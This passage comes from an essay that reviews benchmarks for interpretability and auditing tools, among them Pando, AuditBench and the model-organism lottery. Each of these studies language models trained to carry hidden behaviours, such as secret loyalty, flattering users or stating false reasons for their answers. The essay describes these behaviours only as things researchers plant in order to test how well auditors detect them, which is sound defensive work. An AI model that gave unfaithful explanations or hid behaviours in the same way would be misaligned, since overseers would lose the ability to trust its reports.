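The main test used nine tools that need no examples of the trigger. They generate or assemble images that push the network towards a chosen class, so that the trigger might appear in them. A thousand people took part, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. They picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, and none generally worked when the trigger was a style. These hardest triggers were also the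 ones most like the fault in the tissue classifier, because a style, like contrast, affects the whole image rather than one part of it.

A developer would have a harder task because she would not have a list of eight options. Every question also had a correct answer, so the test could not measure how often a tool suggests a trigger in a network that has none. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find.

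### When the model can simply be asked

Language models make this kind of test harder to interpret, because an investigator can ask them questions. Suppose an investigator with an interpretability tool discovers that a hiring model favours men, and an investigator without the tool does not. The tool seems to have helped, but if the model would have answered "because he is a man" when asked why it chose a candidate, the second investigator could have discovered the bias just by asking.

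*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark designed to remove it. Each model in the benchmark reads ten named fields and answers yes or no. In one scenario, it decides whether to buy a car based on fields such as year, brand, colour and horsepower. The answer follows a hidden decision tree, a sequence of tests such as "is the car red?" in which each result determines the next test. Each tree uses one to four fields, chosen at random. Zhong and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples for each tree and kept the resulting models that followed their tree more than 95% of the time.

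They trained the models in three ways:

- **Faithful explanation.** The model learns to add the true reason to its answer, as in "yes, because logging = Off".
- **No explanation.** The model learns only to answer yes or no.
- **Unfaithful explanation.** The model learns to give a reason taken from a different rule, which shares no fields with the true one.

With three scenarios, four sizes of tree and 20 models for each combination, this made 720 models.

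The investigator sees ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 uses them to write a rule in ordinary language, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers to those 90 inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. One black-box baseline gets only the ten examples. Another also gets the reason the model gives when it is made to continue its answer with "because". Every other investigator gets the ten examples and the output of one interpretability method.

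Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a method can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the method's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Write Acc for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always has X as well. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is mutual information, as in the analysis of leaking masks. If the method's output contains no information about the answer beyond what is in the examples and the explanation, I is zero and the method cannot help an ideal predictor. To raise the predictor's accuracy by 5 percentage points, the output must add at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information (about 0.007 bits).

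### Which methods helped on Pando

The table shows the percentage of answers that each investigator predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points.

| What the investigator had besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
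| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a program searches for fitting trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

(The gradient method adds up saliency scores over the words of each field, and RelP is a more elaborate way of scoring each field's relevance. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there.)

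When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked best. When their explanations were false, asking was slightly worse than having only the examples, and the investigator named fields from the false rule more often than chance (21.8% against 15.2%). RelP and gradients added 2.6 to 4.7 points when explanations were missing or false. The other methods stayed within about a point of the baseline, apart from circuit tracing, which was up to 2.3 points worse.

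The program in the last row makes the gains look less impressive, because it does about as well as the gradient method without looking inside the model. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and has them vote on each new input. On models with unfaithful explanations, it nearly equals RelP. The program has an unfair advantage because it was designed for a rule that is a tree, and an auditor would not know the form of a real model's rule. But its score shows that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten examples. The proof concerns an ideal predictor, so GPT-5.1 might have been able to get some of what RelP added from the examples alone.

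RelP has a clearer lead at identifying which fields the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of named fields that the rule uses and the share of the rule's fields that are named. If the rule uses three fields and the investigator names four, two of them correctly, these shares are 1/2 and 2/3, and the F1 score is 57%. For models without explanations, the average F1 score was 78% with RelP, 68% for the tree program and 62% with the examples alone.

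This score measures something close to what the auditor of a hiring model wants to know, which is whether the model uses gender. It also penalises false alarms, which few of the benchmarks in earlier sections do. Each rule ignores six to nine of the ten fields, so an investigator who named all ten would score only 18% on a rule that uses only one. But the F1 score does not measure the direction or size of each field's effect.

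Prediction became very difficult for rules with four fields, where all the methods in the table scored between 56 and 61%. Always giving the more common answer could score up to about 60%, because Zhong and colleagues let the split between the two answers vary from 40/60 to 60/40. RelP was still much better than the examples alone at naming the fields (57% against 34%), but knowing which fields matter does not tell the investigator where the thresholds are.

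The investigator on Pando also cannot choose which inputs to ask about. An auditor with access to a hiring model could, for example by changing one field of an application at a time. RelP's lead was about 10 points with three examples and shrank with more examples, so an auditor who can run thousands of applications may gain little from RelP. Zhong and colleagues describe letting the investigator choose inputs as a natural next step.

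### Why gradients helped and other methods did not

Zhong and colleagues calculated how strongly each method scored each field in the car models. With the logit lens, which field it was explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the field was in the hidden rule explained only another 2%. With RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read the word "colour", while RelP showed whether the colour affected the answer. This difference between encoding a concept and using it also limits what CAVs can show.

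A gradient measures how the output responds to a change in the input, so it is closely related to concept sensitivity. Gradients worked on Pando partly because every concept there is a labelled piece of the input. Adding up the scores for the words that describe the colour gives a score for the concept "colour". This is impossible for the contrast of a tissue image, which has no specific location, so the Pando result does not weaken the case against saliency maps for such concepts.

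Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours looking for better tools, to see whether any were easy to find. It tried 78 variants, and the best one improved on RelP's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points.

### The model organism lottery

The Pando models are model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to have a known property so that they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a known mutation. Researchers can train a model organism in many ways, and a method's score may depend on which way they chose.

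*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country. Models that had learned the behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. But the researchers did not make sure that the models showed the behaviour equally often, and a model that shows it more often may be easier to catch for that reason alone.

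Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They trained 61 models, based on two small models with about a billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless quirks: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. Six of the seven training methods taught the quirk through demonstrations, artificial documents or pairs of better and worse answers (a technique called DPO), each with or without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh worked the quirk into the answer pairs that the base model's developers had originally used, which is closer to how a real model might acquire an unwanted behaviour.

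They adjusted the training until the different models with each quirk showed it about equally often. With few exceptions, the rates were within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's. They also left out the submarine models trained on artificial documents, because an investigator could guess the quirk from the models' ordinary answers, another case of the elicitation confounder.

One of the tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator who used it identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 further models, called students, on answers written by models that already had a quirk. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but the investigator's success depended greatly on how the teachers had learned it:

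| Models tested | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Students of models trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on artificial documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on answer pairs | 5.6% |

A research group that ran its experiment correctly would recommend the oracle if the group tested it only on the first kind of model, but not if it was tested only on the last kind.

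Researchers also can't correct for this by picking the "hard" training method, because which method is hardest depends on the quirk, tool and base model. Mixing in unrelated text is supposed to make a quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it lowered the success rate substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Chance seems to explain little of this variation, since shuffling the training data barely changed the results, though Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake quirk.

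The strongest results generally required comparing the model with its original version, from before it had the quirk. An auditor examining a company's hiring model will rarely have a version known to be fair. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways, and matching and reporting the strength of the behaviour. Their models are very small and the quirks harmless, so the size of these differences in large models is unknown.

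### Damaged model organisms

Training a model only on car purchases can also damage its other abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 of the Pando models that had learned to answer without explanations. The quality of these models' ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Their written reasoning on school mathematics scored only 47%, where 100% means a judge cannot tell it from the original's.

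Wang and colleagues retrained these models on the same rules with answer pairs, which repaired much of the damage. In their example, the released model writes nothing when asked to explain its decision, while the retrained one gives a reason. The damage may therefore have made questioning some Pando models pointless, which would make the black-box baseline look weaker than it is.

It may also have affected the verdict on the logit lens. When Wang and colleagues reran nine tools on the retrained models, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 of the models from the lottery study, its success also correlated with general knowledge (0.76), though 19 models with three different quirks are too few to rule out other explanations.

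These findings suggest that realism can make a model organism harder or easier to interpret. In the lottery study, working a quirk into the original training data made it harder to find, but with the logit lens, quirks were easier to read in models that had stayed closer to normal. A score on a badly made model organism could therefore be too high or too low, and the researcher can't tell which from the score.

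As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues average the trained model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained)

With q = 1 the model keeps the full quirk and all the damage, and with q = 0 it has neither. A value in between can keep most of the quirk and repair some of the damage. Wang and colleagues used this to build models with biases that an auditor might look for. The models lean towards rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and low doses when the patient is Asian. To check that a bias depends on the patient's trait, they also measure how often the model gives the biased answer in matching cases without that trait. This is a negative control for the model itself, and every benchmark with planted properties should have one.

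### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid these problems by starting from behaviour that a model already has. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 read a model's answers to real users and pick out odd ones. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining a short program and gave the wrong range for a function whose inputs were called "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The names were the cause, since it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

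Each such edit becomes a test question. A second language model reads the conversation and judges whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is "yes" if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. The "no" cases are good negative controls because those edits seemed promising enough to try.

Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor one of three tools that read activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of them improved predictions over reading the conversation alone for either model they examined, and using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor did not change this. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But among edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions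 in ordinary sentences stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

The evidence that planted behaviour is easier to find is incomplete. All three tools had done well in earlier tests with planted behaviour, but sparse autoencoders had failed to help on Pando, where the behaviour was also planted, and Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, which had helped on Pando. The tasks also differ, since the investigator had to discover a behaviour in the earlier tests and here had to predict which edit would change a behaviour it could already see. A fair comparison would use the same tools and the same task on planted and natural behaviour.

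Karvonen and colleagues point out that the prediction task is not useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. The task is a proxy for cases where nobody has thought of the right edit yet. A tool that suggested renaming the inputs would help a developer even if it could not predict the result, but the suggestion would not count towards its score on this test.

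### Do models solve olympiad problems robustly?

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which Štefánik and colleagues proposed in 2026, also concerns behaviour that nobody planted. Each entry receives a mathematical olympiad problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. The changes include rewording the problem, renaming variables, introducing typing errors, adding irrelevant information and moving the same mathematics to a different setting. Some altered problems have no solution, and the model has to detect this.

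Mathematicians turn each problem into a template with a short program that calculates the answer, so the organisers can generate as many new versions as they like. A case counts as not robust if the model fails on most of the altered versions. The organisers plan to use 180 problems, 150 for training and 30 kept secret for the test, and at least half of each set will never have appeared on the internet. With eight or more models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The score is the percentage of cases an entry classifies correctly.

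Strong models do fail in this way. GPT-5.2 solved one problem in every attempt, but in only 60% of attempts after it was reworded. Typing errors in another problem reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these examples to show that the method works, so the examples do not show how common such failures are. If each figure comes from ten attempts, as the round numbers suggest, Gemini's drop could easily be due to chance.

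In their proposal, Štefánik and colleagues report results for two simple baselines on one model with 8 billion parameters. A small classifier that reads the model's activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5), and one that uses signs of the model's confidence as it reasons was right 69% of the time (±10). Guessing would give 50%. According to the competition's website, entries are due by 25 October 2026 and a workshop is planned for 11 December.

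"Robust" here describes the model, whereas in the earlier robustness tests it described an explanation. The two kinds of robustness can conflict. If a typing error makes a model abandon a sound derivation and guess, a correct explanation has to change too, which would lower its score in those tests. In this competition, revealing that change would count in an entry's favour.

If some models are robust on most problems and others on few, an entry could also score well simply by identifying which model it has been given and answering with that model's usual label. The organisers say the public data will cover every type of model in the test, which makes this easier. They also plan to report the results for each model separately, which should expose such entries. The 240 test cases come from only 30 problems, so small differences between entries will mean little.

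### Winning without an explanation

The baseline that uses confidence did better than the one that reads activations, but it doesn't explain the model's behaviour. It can warn a user that a model may fail on a reworded problem, but not that the model was relying on the names of the variables. The competition's rules allow this, and an entry could win in the same way, because the only required output is a label. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues' predictor only has to give a probability. Pando requires more, since its investigator has to write down a rule that a person could read, although the tool may supply only a list of scores.

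Casper doesn't object to a method winning this way. In *EIS II*, a blog post, he argues that interpretability tools are interchangeable with anything else that helps people describe, test or repair a model. He imagines two researchers whose image classifier makes offensive mistakes about Black people. One works hard to explain the network's neurons in detail, but a repair based on that explanation makes the mistakes worse. The other looks at the training data, notices that it has hardly any images of Black people, adds more and mostly solves the problem.

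The argument is convincing for someone choosing between two models for a mathematics tutor, who only needs to know which will handle badly typed questions better. But the second researcher succeeded because he found something he could name and act on. The developer of the tissue classifier needs the same. If she is warned only that it may fail at another hospital, she won't know to even out the contrast. Similarly, if an auditor tells a company only that its hiring model is probably unfair, the company won't know what to change. A rejected applicant also has a stronger claim to a reason than to a probability.

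None of these benchmarks scores estimates of effect size. Wang and colleagues' clinical models would be a good place to add this. An investigator could estimate how much more often a model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and the researchers could compare that figure with the difference they measure on the matching cases. They could also include some unbiased models, for which the correct estimate is zero.
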